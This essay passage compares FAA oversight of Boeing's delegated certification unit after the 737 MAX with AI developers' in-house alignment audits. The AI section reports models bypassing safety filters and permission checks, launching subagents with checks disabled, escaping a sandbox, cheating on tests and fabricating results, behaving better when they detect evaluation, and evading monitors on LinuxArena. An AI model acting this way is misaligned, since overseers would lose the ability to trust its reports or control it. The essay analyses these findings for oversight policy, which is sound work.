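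The limit exempts tasks that the FAA considers routine. It also depends on someone recognizing that a failure could be hazardous, so a manufacturer that rates the danger too low could keep a system out of the FAA's view.

Congress addressed this weakness by requiring disclosure. A manufacturer must now describe to the FAA any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, however minor the manufacturer thinks a failure would be. It must also disclose any handling fault that it needs software to correct. Both requirements cover MCAS. The manufacturer must also report any new information or design change that would materially alter what it submitted, as Boeing would have had to do when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

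The disclosure duty may be the part of the Act that helps unit members most. The company now has the main duty to disclose, so the FAA depends less on employees volunteering bad news, such as the test pilot's slow response to MCAS in the simulator.

A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under its agreement with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had stood to lose at least that much on every aircraft, so the fine alone would be a weak deterrent on a large programme. The FAA's power to refuse the certificate is a greater threat.

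### Whistleblowers

The Act extended federal whistleblower law, which already covered airline employees, to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. An employee punished for reporting a safety violation can complain to the Department of Labor. This remedy comes after the harm, and the employee has to show that the report and the punishment are connected.

Congress also told the FAA to require manufacturers to run a safety management system, with a confidential way for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. Companies must send the FAA a summary of these reports at least twice a year. The FAA issued the rule in April 2024, according to testimony published by the Department of Transportation. The Act's timetable called for it by early 2023.

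The Act opens its new appeals process for disputed certification decisions to FAA employees and manufacturers, but does not list unit members. A member who loses an argument inside Boeing can call the FAA, but cannot appeal in that role.

### The 2022 renewal and the expert panel

When Boeing's ODA came up for renewal in May 2022, Boeing asked for five years and the FAA gave it three. Senator Maria Cantwell quoted the agency's reasons in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). Ian Won, who managed the FAA's Boeing office, had written that the agency would review improvements in areas including interference, independence, the unit's audits of itself and the safety management system. The FAA expected "verification and confirmation of effective implementation" before the next renewal. The FAA also required that members be able to "act without interference by company officials",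 as Air Freight News reported in *US FAA extends program allowing Boeing to conduct agency tasks like inspections*.

A short renewal gave the FAA some leverage without requiring it to take over Boeing's certification work. The condition also suggested that, 17 months after the Act, the FAA still considered interference a problem.

The Act also gave the FAA 30 days to convene an independent panel to review companies that hold an ODA for airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late. Congress had specified 24 seats, divided among NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, other companies with ODAs and independent experts. A finding needed the support of at least ten members to go into the report, and a recommendation needed 18.

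The panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024, in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Its members had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews at six company sites.

The panel reported that Boeing had reorganized the management of its ODA, which reduced the opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them, and was telling employees clearly that members were independent. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough ranking, the order in which a company would lay people off. It concluded that this possibility affected members' ability to do their work for the FAA.

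Some interviewees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the panel also saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (Isidore and Wallace, 2024) reports that Boeing's documents described a strong safety culture, but the panel did not find "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" to match.

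The panel's evidence is broader than Boeing's 2016 survey of its unit members, and its endorsement rules make it unlikely that one faction wrote the conclusions. The panel did not establish how often managers had punished a member through pay. The finding is still important because the Act's ban is worst at handling pressure through pay, which an employer can exert without making a threat if engineers know who sets their salaries.

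In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

### Pressure in the factories

In January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts that should have held it were missing. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and ordered Boeing to produce an improvement plan, which the company submitted that May.

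Also in May 2024, Boeing surveyed its employees. Only 47% answered favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards", according to a staff memo by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). Some of the other 53% may have given neutral answers rather than reported lower standards, and the survey also covered employees other than unit members. But the result suggests that the schedule was still influencing work that unit members would later have to approve.

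The Transportation Department's Inspector General had by then begun an audit of how the FAA supervised 737 and 787 production. People had complained to Congress, the FAA and the Inspector General about production faults and undue pressure on Boeing staff, according to AVweb's *DOT To Audit FAA Oversight Of Boeing 737 And 787 Production*. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), published that October, judged the FAA's processes ineffective. The agency did not use data to decide what to audit, and its audits were not designed to assess Boeing's production comprehensively, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024).

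The auditors also examined an attempt to restore one of Boeing's powers. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production faults. In August 2023, officials supervising Boeing asked their superiors to give the power back, citing steady improvement in quality. The auditors found that the FAA's own data pointed to a decline, according to Cantwell's letter. View from the Wing, a travel blog that favours delegation, reports that the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections. Senior officials had not approved the request when the door plug blew out.

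That August, a supplier had shipped Boeing the fuselage that later lost its door plug. The FAA had no specific, measurable criteria for deciding when Boeing should get its powers back. The Inspector General recommended that it set some, and the FAA agreed to do so by September 30, 2025. Without criteria, officials could choose which figures counted as improvement, and Boeing's unit members could not know what standard they had to meet.

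The auditors also counted 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. These reports show that at least some complaints reached the regulator through the channel set up by the Act. A rise in reports could mean that managers were interfering more, or that members trusted the channel more. To interpret the number, the FAA would need to know how many members had felt pressure and stayed silent, which it could learn only from a confidential survey or interviews.

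### The 2025 renewal and the proposed fines

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for another three years. In a statement quoted by Air Freight News, the agency said it had "closely monitored specific criteria and saw improvements in most areas". The statement did not identify the areas that had not improved. Three years earlier, Won had asked for confirmation that Boeing's improvements were working, and improvement in "most areas" does not fully confirm that. Keeping the shorter three-year term suggests that the FAA was not fully satisfied.

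Four months later, on September 12, 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's 737 factory and at the supplier Spirit AeroSystems. It also alleged that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

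Boeing could contest these allegations, but they are the clearest example since the Act of the conduct it was supposed to stop. The incident happened during the three years in which Boeing had to show that unit members could work without interference. The FAA was issuing 737 MAX airworthiness certificates itself at the time, so the approval in question was presumably an earlier step, and the FAA's taking back the job of issuing the final certificate had not freed unit members from the delivery schedule.

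The case also reflects well on the member, who by the FAA's account had judged the aircraft correctly. It is not clear from the allegation whether the member then signed, or whether the FAA learned of the incident from the member, from Boeing or from its own inspectors. These facts would be better evidence of how well the reforms work than the size of the fine is. The protections worked if the member refused and reported the pressure, but not if the member signed and the FAA found out by chance.

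### Alternating weeks

On September 29, 2025, 17 days after proposing the fines, the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing's unit members and the FAA's inspectors alternated weeks issuing them. The FAA (2025) said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality before making the change and planned to use the inspectors' freed time to watch critical stages of assembly, examine trends and check that employees could report problems without retribution.

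The arrangement resembled an experiment in some ways. Boeing and the FAA were judging aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so a general improvement or decline in Boeing's workmanship should have affected the findings of both. In July 2026 the FAA announced that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. It restored Boeing's power to issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20.

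The announcement contained no figures for how many aircraft each side had certified or how many faults each had found, and the FAA did not state how serious the faults were or how large a difference it would still have called comparable. It also did not define a "production quality finding". If the term means faults that inspectors recorded before issuing a certificate, similar numbers suggest that the two groups were about equally strict. If it means faults found after the certificate was issued, similar numbers suggest that the groups let through about the same number of bad aircraft. Neither that announcement nor the one at the start of the trial set out the criteria that the Inspector General had asked for.

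On either reading, the result is mild evidence in Boeing's favour. If unit members had been approving aircraft under pressure, they would probably have recorded fewer common faults than the FAA's inspectors, and a large gap would probably have shown within eight months.

The trial was much less able to detect rare and dangerous faults. At 38 aircraft a month, the production cap in force in May 2025, eight months would yield about 300 737 MAXs, or 150 for each side. Suppose that laxer inspection would let one extra dangerous fault through in every 1,000 aircraft. The chance that no such fault would occur among Boeing's 150 is:

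(1 − 0.001)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86

The trial would therefore miss the difference about six times out of seven, even if the FAA eventually detected every fault that occurred.

Because Boeing and the FAA took turns, each aircraft also normally had only one certifier. To learn how often each side missed something, the FAA could have had both inspect the same aircraft without seeing each other's results. Without that test, comparable findings could mean that both sides overlooked the same things. This is realistic, because FAA inspectors can miss defects too. View from the Wing points out that the FAA was issuing the certificates itself in October 2023, when Boeing delivered the aircraft that later lost its door plug.

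The blog concludes from the trial that having the FAA issue the certificates would add no safety value. This may be right for the final check. Inspectors looking at a finished aircraft may not be able to see bolts behind its interior panels, whoever employs them, but an inspector on the assembly line might notice that workers had not fitted them. The FAA made a similar argument for moving its inspectors earlier in the process. But the two sets of inspections could also have produced comparable findings because neither added much, so the trial does not show that a certifier's employer makes no difference where the certifier's judgement matters more.

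The unit members also knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own. Boeing's managers had good reason not to interfere with them, since regaining the power to clear jets was crucial to increasing production and deliveries, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). The trial shows how the unit behaved when Boeing had an unusually strong reason not to interfere. Now that Boeing has the power back, that reason is weaker, and the FAA no longer has weeks of clearing jets itself to compare with Boeing's. The FAA could have kept a few such weeks, at unpredictable times, to see whether the findings stayed comparable, but it plans to rely on inspections, audits and monitoring of production instead.

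### Why the trial says little about design approvals

The drawings of a 737 MAX specify which bolts belong in the door plug, and a person issuing an airworthiness certificate can count them if they are visible. Approving a design often requires judging whether an assumption, such as how quickly pilots will react, is sound.

Design approvals would also be much harder to compare. A factory builds hundreds of similar aircraft a year, but a manufacturer submits a particular safety assessment only once, so the FAA and Boeing's unit could not review equivalent ones in alternate weeks. The FAA could instead have its own engineers and Boeing's unit members assess the same document separately, then compare their objections. This would take engineers' time, which delegation is supposed to save, and would miss anything the document omitted that neither group knew about.

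Design errors can also go undetected for years. The first 737 MAX crash came 19 months after the FAA approved the design, so an eight-month comparison that ended shortly after the approval would not have revealed any problem with the decision on MCAS.

Design engineers in the unit also face different pressures from inspectors, because Boeing's managers have more to lose from an independent engineer. An inspector checking a finished aircraft may have to delay one delivery. An engineer who objects to a safety assessment may delay a whole programme, or lead the FAA to require pilot training that makes every aircraft less attractive to airlines.

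The restored power covers only the certificates for individual aircraft. As View from the Wing notes, it does not allow Boeing to approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10. The parts of the 2020 Act meant to prevent another MCAS, such as the disclosure duty and the limit on delegating critical systems, played no role in the trial. The expert panel looked at design as well as production and found that pay could still be used against unit members. Its review remains the most relevant evidence on whether Boeing's design certifiers are independent.

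The Inspector General was examining the FAA again in 2026, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, an article on the German aviation site airliners.de. The audit covers the agency's supervision of Boeing, other aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, so it could help to show whether the problems found in 2024 are peculiar to Boeing or come from delegation. The auditors could also ask for the figures from the alternating-weeks trial, which the FAA left out of its announcement.

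## How AI companies audit the alignment of their own models

The FAA supervises Boeing's certification unit, and the Inspector General audits the FAA. AI developers audit their models without supervision of this kind, and most of what the public knows about the audits comes from the developers. They usually publish a system card for each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found.

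### Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers on September 1, 2026. It released the same model to the general public under the name Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards that block some requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model has more than 200 pages, about 50 of them on alignment. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

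Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training, before it judges the version it plans to release. Its employees had also used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work, so the auditors could draw on real use as well as staged tests. Employees had less experience with it than with an earlier model, Mythos 5, so Anthropic considered its evidence somewhat weaker.

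While employees used the model, automated monitors caught rare cases in which it worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started subordinate agents with the permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The auditors also reviewed training records for signs that the model had cheated on exercises, lied, or reasoned about how its answers would be graded.

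Anthropic calls its automated behavioural audit the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. In this type of test, one AI model plays a user or simulates a workplace, the model under audit responds, and an AI judge scores the exchange for behaviour such as deception. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

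Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the size of the audit for Anthropic's next model at roughly 2,000 scenarios. That is a small number for finding rare faults. If a model did something once in 10,000 ordinary interactions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 2,000 of them would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Auditors are more likely to find faults when they give the model temptations and conflicts that seldom arise in ordinary use. But a person or a model has to come up with these situations first, so audits are better at finding faults that the auditors expect.

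Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could evade monitoring if it tried. On LinuxArena, which measures whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. The monitor was an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a comparable test, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings against Claude Opus 4.6, the monitor Anthropic was using at the time.

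Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more capable of undermining its oversight than Mythos Preview had been when the company deployed it. This standard treats the earlier release as acceptable and tests only whether the new one is much worse. Several small increases in risk could each pass such a test while the total became serious. The FAA's rule for amended type certificates has a similar weakness, because it focuses review on what has changed.

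Anthropic uses the results in a broader argument, which it publishes in a periodic risk report and updates with each model. The argument includes claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, rather than the alignment audits, had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

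Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model achieved the best score so far on the behavioural audit, to which the company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment testing still had limits. In another test, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned boundaries about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless kept the risk rating at "low" in the model's *System Card* (2026). That caution seems right, since a better score can mean either that the model behaves better or that it has become better at recognizing a test.

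### Who reviews the results and who decides

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, described Anthropic's review process as of February 2026. One internal team tested a model for dangerous capabilities, and another, the Alignment Stress Testing team, critiqued the first team's work. The results then went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also collaborated with outsiders, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the decision. This account covers capability tests, and Anthropic may review its alignment assessments differently.

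Having a team whose job is to criticize the assessment is an advantage over what happened with MCAS, where unit members who had doubts took them to colleagues whose job did not include criticizing the assessment. But the team at Anthropic answers to the same chief executive as the people it criticizes, and he is also responsible for running the business.

thezvi thought that formal tests no longer settled much, and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". For Opus 4.6, the company could no longer use its tests to rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research, so it relied on a survey of its own employees. The blogger considered other developers' procedures worse.

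OpenAI also makes its decisions internally. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and advised OpenAI's leaders, who decided. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year, a corporate governance body was responsible for approval.

The companies differ more in what they publish. OpenAI admitted in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. But the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the preceding version's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google had given only a brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro and had withheld some results. Anthropic had published 150 pages on its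 own model but had also withheld some results.

These comparisons come from one commentator, and the comparison with Google dates from late 2025. Length is also a poor measure of rigour. Still, readers can only dispute results that are published.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own alignment tests on the other's models, and both published their findings that August. A rival has less reason than a colleague to overlook a fault, and it may test for things that the developer's own staff did not consider. But the models were already on the market, so the results came too late to affect their release. Competitors are also unlikely to show each other their training methods or confidential records, which limits how thorough such an exchange can be.

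### What outsiders saw

METR, the nonprofit that later placed staff inside Anthropic, examined several of these models in 2026. The table shows what the companies gave METR and what METR tried to find out.

| Model | Material and access | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | An unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, with other material | Whether Anthropic's reasoning about that risk was sound |
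| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Remote access to the final model and a version labelled "railfree"; the model's raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | Mainly what the model could do |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Remote access for 10 business days, with visible reasoning; scores on 212 benchmarks; a questionnaire; an interview with one employee | Whether the model could automate AI research |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Remote access for 10 business days | Whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic |

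For the two newest Claude models, METR's work did not check the alignment audit. METR (2026) stated that its summary on Opus 5.5 did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. The summary also did not verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies. Another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, ran an exercise on biological risk with Mythos 5.1, so its work on that model did not address alignment either.

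One outside tester did find a problem relevant to alignment when it saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain the model, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it.

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the benchmark scores. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, places this kind of work low on a scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception by the company. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible.

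The timing of outside tests leaves another gap. Anthropic's employees used Mythos 5.1 before the public could, and a harmful model could do damage inside the company that built it. According to Gomez and colleagues, outside checks currently don't cover most of the risks of using a powerful model internally before its release.

The companies also had some control over what METR could publish. Anthropic could review and edit the summary on Opus 5.5, though METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. To publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not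 to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Even with these limits, METR could show where a company's measurements were unreliable. It tried to estimate the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The model often exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

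METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage came closest to an outside check of an alignment audit. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on February 11 and sent METR a revised version on March 3. METR (2026) reviewed both and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the content of the revised one. It promised to review the published text again if it differed in ways that affected METR's opinion. As in the FAA's review of a safety assessment, the outside reviewer started with a document the company had written. But Anthropic had already released the model, and METR could not have withheld approval.

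### How the position differs from Boeing's

Boeing's unit members hold a public office, and the FAA has a say in who holds it. In-house alignment auditors hold no such office, and the AI developer alone appoints them and can reassign them, which leaves them in a weaker position than Boeing's certifiers. The one advantage of the AI arrangement is that readers of a system card know the company wrote it, whereas a Boeing employee's finding carries the FAA's name.

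No regulator reserves the critical questions for its own review, either. The FAA at first retained most of the 737 MAX certification plans for its own review, and Boeing could not sell the aircraft without the agency's approval. Anthropic decided which questions about Mythos 5.1 outsiders would examine, and no agency had to approve its alignment assessment before release. Governments do have some influence. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California and European Union laws, and Buntz reported in June 2026 that a US export-control directive was keeping an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, from the public. But such a directive does not require anyone to review an alignment audit. The AI auditor's position is therefore weaker here too, though MCAS shows that reserving a question for the regulator helps only if the regulator understands it.

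The lack of an agreed standard for auditing AI models has both drawbacks and benefits. Boeing's engineers had to meet numerical limits on the probability of a dangerous failure. Anthropic's rating of "low" risk has no such number behind it, and the company writes the claims, collects the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough. It can also drop tests that are no longer informative. For Mythos 5.1, it skipped a set of automated tests of AI research skills because recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of them. That is a sensible reason, but a regulator would normally want to approve the change.

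On the other hand, a fixed standard can narrow what a certifier reports, as it did for the unit members who assessed MCAS. An alignment auditor is supposed to look for danger itself, and has too few standards to stop at checking compliance. Anthropic also publishes unfavorable findings about its models, such as evidence that Mythos 5.1 might be harder to monitor, whereas Boeing kept its assumptions about pilots to itself. In these two respects the AI auditor is better placed than Boeing's certifiers were, as long as the company keeps publishing such findings.

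An approved aircraft design stays the same until the manufacturer applies to change it, whereas a developer can change a model or the software around it at any time. The safeguards on Fable 5.1, for example, usually pass a flagged request to the older Opus 4.8, so the public sometimes receives answers from a different model. Anthropic assessed the effect of this switch in its audit, but the company could add others later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

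An alignment audit goes out of date faster than a type certificate. Aviation had a milder version of this problem when Boeing made MCAS more powerful without updating its safety assessment. AI developers can fix faults faster, since they can replace or withdraw a model they host within hours, while regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. But a quick fix helps only if the developer finds the fault and the harm is reversible.

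The most serious disadvantage is that an AI model may be able to tell that someone is testing it and behave better. Aircraft certification has no counterpart to this problem, since MCAS could not recognize a simulator. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. The second part of thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that some misaligned behaviour rose modestly when researchers inhibited the model's awareness of being evaluated. This means that the ordinary audit had made the model look somewhat better than it was.

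For the same reason, a clean result is hard to interpret. METR was partly reassured by the faults it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, because a company that detects and reports obvious misbehaviour would probably also detect worse tendencies. It gave OpenAI credit for not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Punishing a model for this reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought ordinary pre-release evaluations could not settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

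In-house auditors are better placed than anyone else to examine a model's training records and internal computations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. But they are much worse off than Boeing's certifiers, because they have to ask whether the model is reacting to being tested.

AI developers also use their own models as auditors. Opus 4.8 monitors other Claude models at Anthropic, and the system card for Mythos 5.1 includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. thezvi described Opus 4.6 as "mostly evaluated by Claude". Using models gives developers far more auditing capacity than the FAA or Boeing has, because a model can read thousands of transcripts in the time an engineer takes to read a few. A model also has no career to put at risk by reporting problems.

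But models from one developer may share blind spots, as Boeing's engineers shared assumptions about how pilots would react. A judge trained on similar data and toward similar goals may accept the same doubtful behaviour as the audited model, so their agreement would be weak evidence. A monitor can also fall behind the models it watches, which is why Anthropic's change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 mattered for the LinuxArena comparison. The AI auditor is therefore less independent than Boeing's, though it allows more of the work to be checked. Human auditors can partly make up for the lack of independence by reading samples of the transcripts themselves and using models from other developers as judges.

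## Whether in-house alignment auditors face the same pressures

Congress could read Boeing's emails, and a whistleblower gave it the company's survey of its unit members. There is less evidence about AI developers, and it comes mostly from company statements, journalists and former employees, few of whom audited models. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, drew the most attention, but according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic knowledge. He can therefore describe the company, but not how it audits models.

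The table therefore grades the evidence for each pressure. A document is a text issued by a company or signed by its staff, and named testimony comes from an identifiable person. Press reports based on unnamed sources are weaker than either. Inference means the circumstances make a pressure likely, but no one has described it.

| Pressure | Strongest evidence at AI developers | Grade | Compared with Boeing |
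|---|---|---|---|
| Release schedule | Short intervals between models | Inference | Similar incentive, much weaker evidence |
| Rivalry | Anthropic's revised safety policy | Document | At least as strong |
| Pay and equity | Terms that OpenAI attached to equity until 2024 | Named testimony | Probably stronger |
| Career and reporting line | OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers | Named testimony, which OpenAI disputes | Stronger, since no regulator supports the auditor |
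| Conflicting duties | The same dismissals | Named testimony, which OpenAI disputes | Similar to Boeing before 2020 |
| Fear of speaking out | An open letter from 13 current and former employees | Document | Unclear without a survey |
| Loyalty to the mission | One former researcher's account | Named testimony | Probably stronger |

### Schedules and rivals

Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. AI developers work to shorter schedules. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases come about 110 days apart and that a rapid internal review takes six to eight weeks. A review that began when a model was finished would therefore take up 40% to 50% of the time before the next release. But auditors can start on earlier snapshots of a model, as Anthropic's do, and a short interval between releases does not prove that anyone ended an audit early.

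The most direct testimony favours the company. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may not have seen much of how it prepares a release.

A lack of resources can limit an audit as much as a lack of time. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that his team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. This is good evidence that a safety team lost an internal contest for resources, but it is two years old, and the team researched how to control future systems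 and was not responsible for auditing each release.

There is better evidence on rivalry. Coxon said OpenAI and Anthropic were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from its share price. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies equally.

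Anthropic's own policy is stronger evidence than his account. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles severe risks. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and now would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A rival's progress can therefore affect what happens after an auditor finds a serious problem. Competition from Airbus gave Boeing a reason to hurry, but the FAA's rules did not let a unit member use Airbus's lead as a reason to accept a weaker design.

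The change affects the company's decision more directly than the auditor's finding. An auditor can still report that a model is dangerous, but one who expects the company to continue anyway has less reason to spend weeks establishing the danger or to argue with colleagues about it.

### Pay and equity

The FAA's expert panel found that Boeing could still use salaries and the order of layoffs against unit members. AI developers also pay their staff in equity, and OpenAI once used it to restrict what people said after they left. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had to choose in 2024 between nearly $2 million in vested equity and his right to warn the public about the company's technology. To be sure of keeping the equity, he would have had to sign a lifelong promise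 not to disparage OpenAI. He refused, and the company backed down after press coverage.

This threat went further than a threat to an engineer's next pay rise, because it put at risk what an employee had already earned and applied when they left, just as they should have become free to speak. The episode is evidence of what a developer was willing to try, but because OpenAI withdrew the threat, it does not show that auditors are under the same restriction now.

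Ordinary share ownership is a more current concern. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and OpenAI was also preparing to go public. An auditor with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if an adverse finding lowered the share price by 5%.

Equity could also make an auditor more careful, since a disaster after release would cost shareholders far more than a delay. Whether it does depends on when the auditor expects to sell and how likely the disaster seems. Boeing's managers had a lot to lose from a crash but still thought the risk from MCAS was small. It is not publicly known how much equity alignment auditors hold or whether their bonuses depend on releases, so the effect of pay on their work is an inference.

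### Careers and conflicting duties

The closest parallel to interference with a unit member is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

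OpenAI told Korbak that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI told Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denies leaking the company's intellectual property. In their published letter, the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

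OpenAI gave a different account on October 9. It said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement.

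In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Wiblin suspects that the stated reasons were pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person although all three meetings took place at the same time. But a single leak investigation could also end in three simultaneous meetings, and Wiblin cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the dismissals began with such an investigation. An AI developer has to be able to dismiss people who reveal its secrets. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right from what the two sides have published.

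Two earlier cases at OpenAI have the same problem. Woo and Palazzolo, citing one unnamed source, report that in 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one could prove retaliation.

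The uncertainty may affect the remaining auditors. An employee who knows that a colleague was fired for leaking a particular file can avoid doing the same, but if the company does not explain the breach, a cautious employee may avoid outside evaluators altogether.

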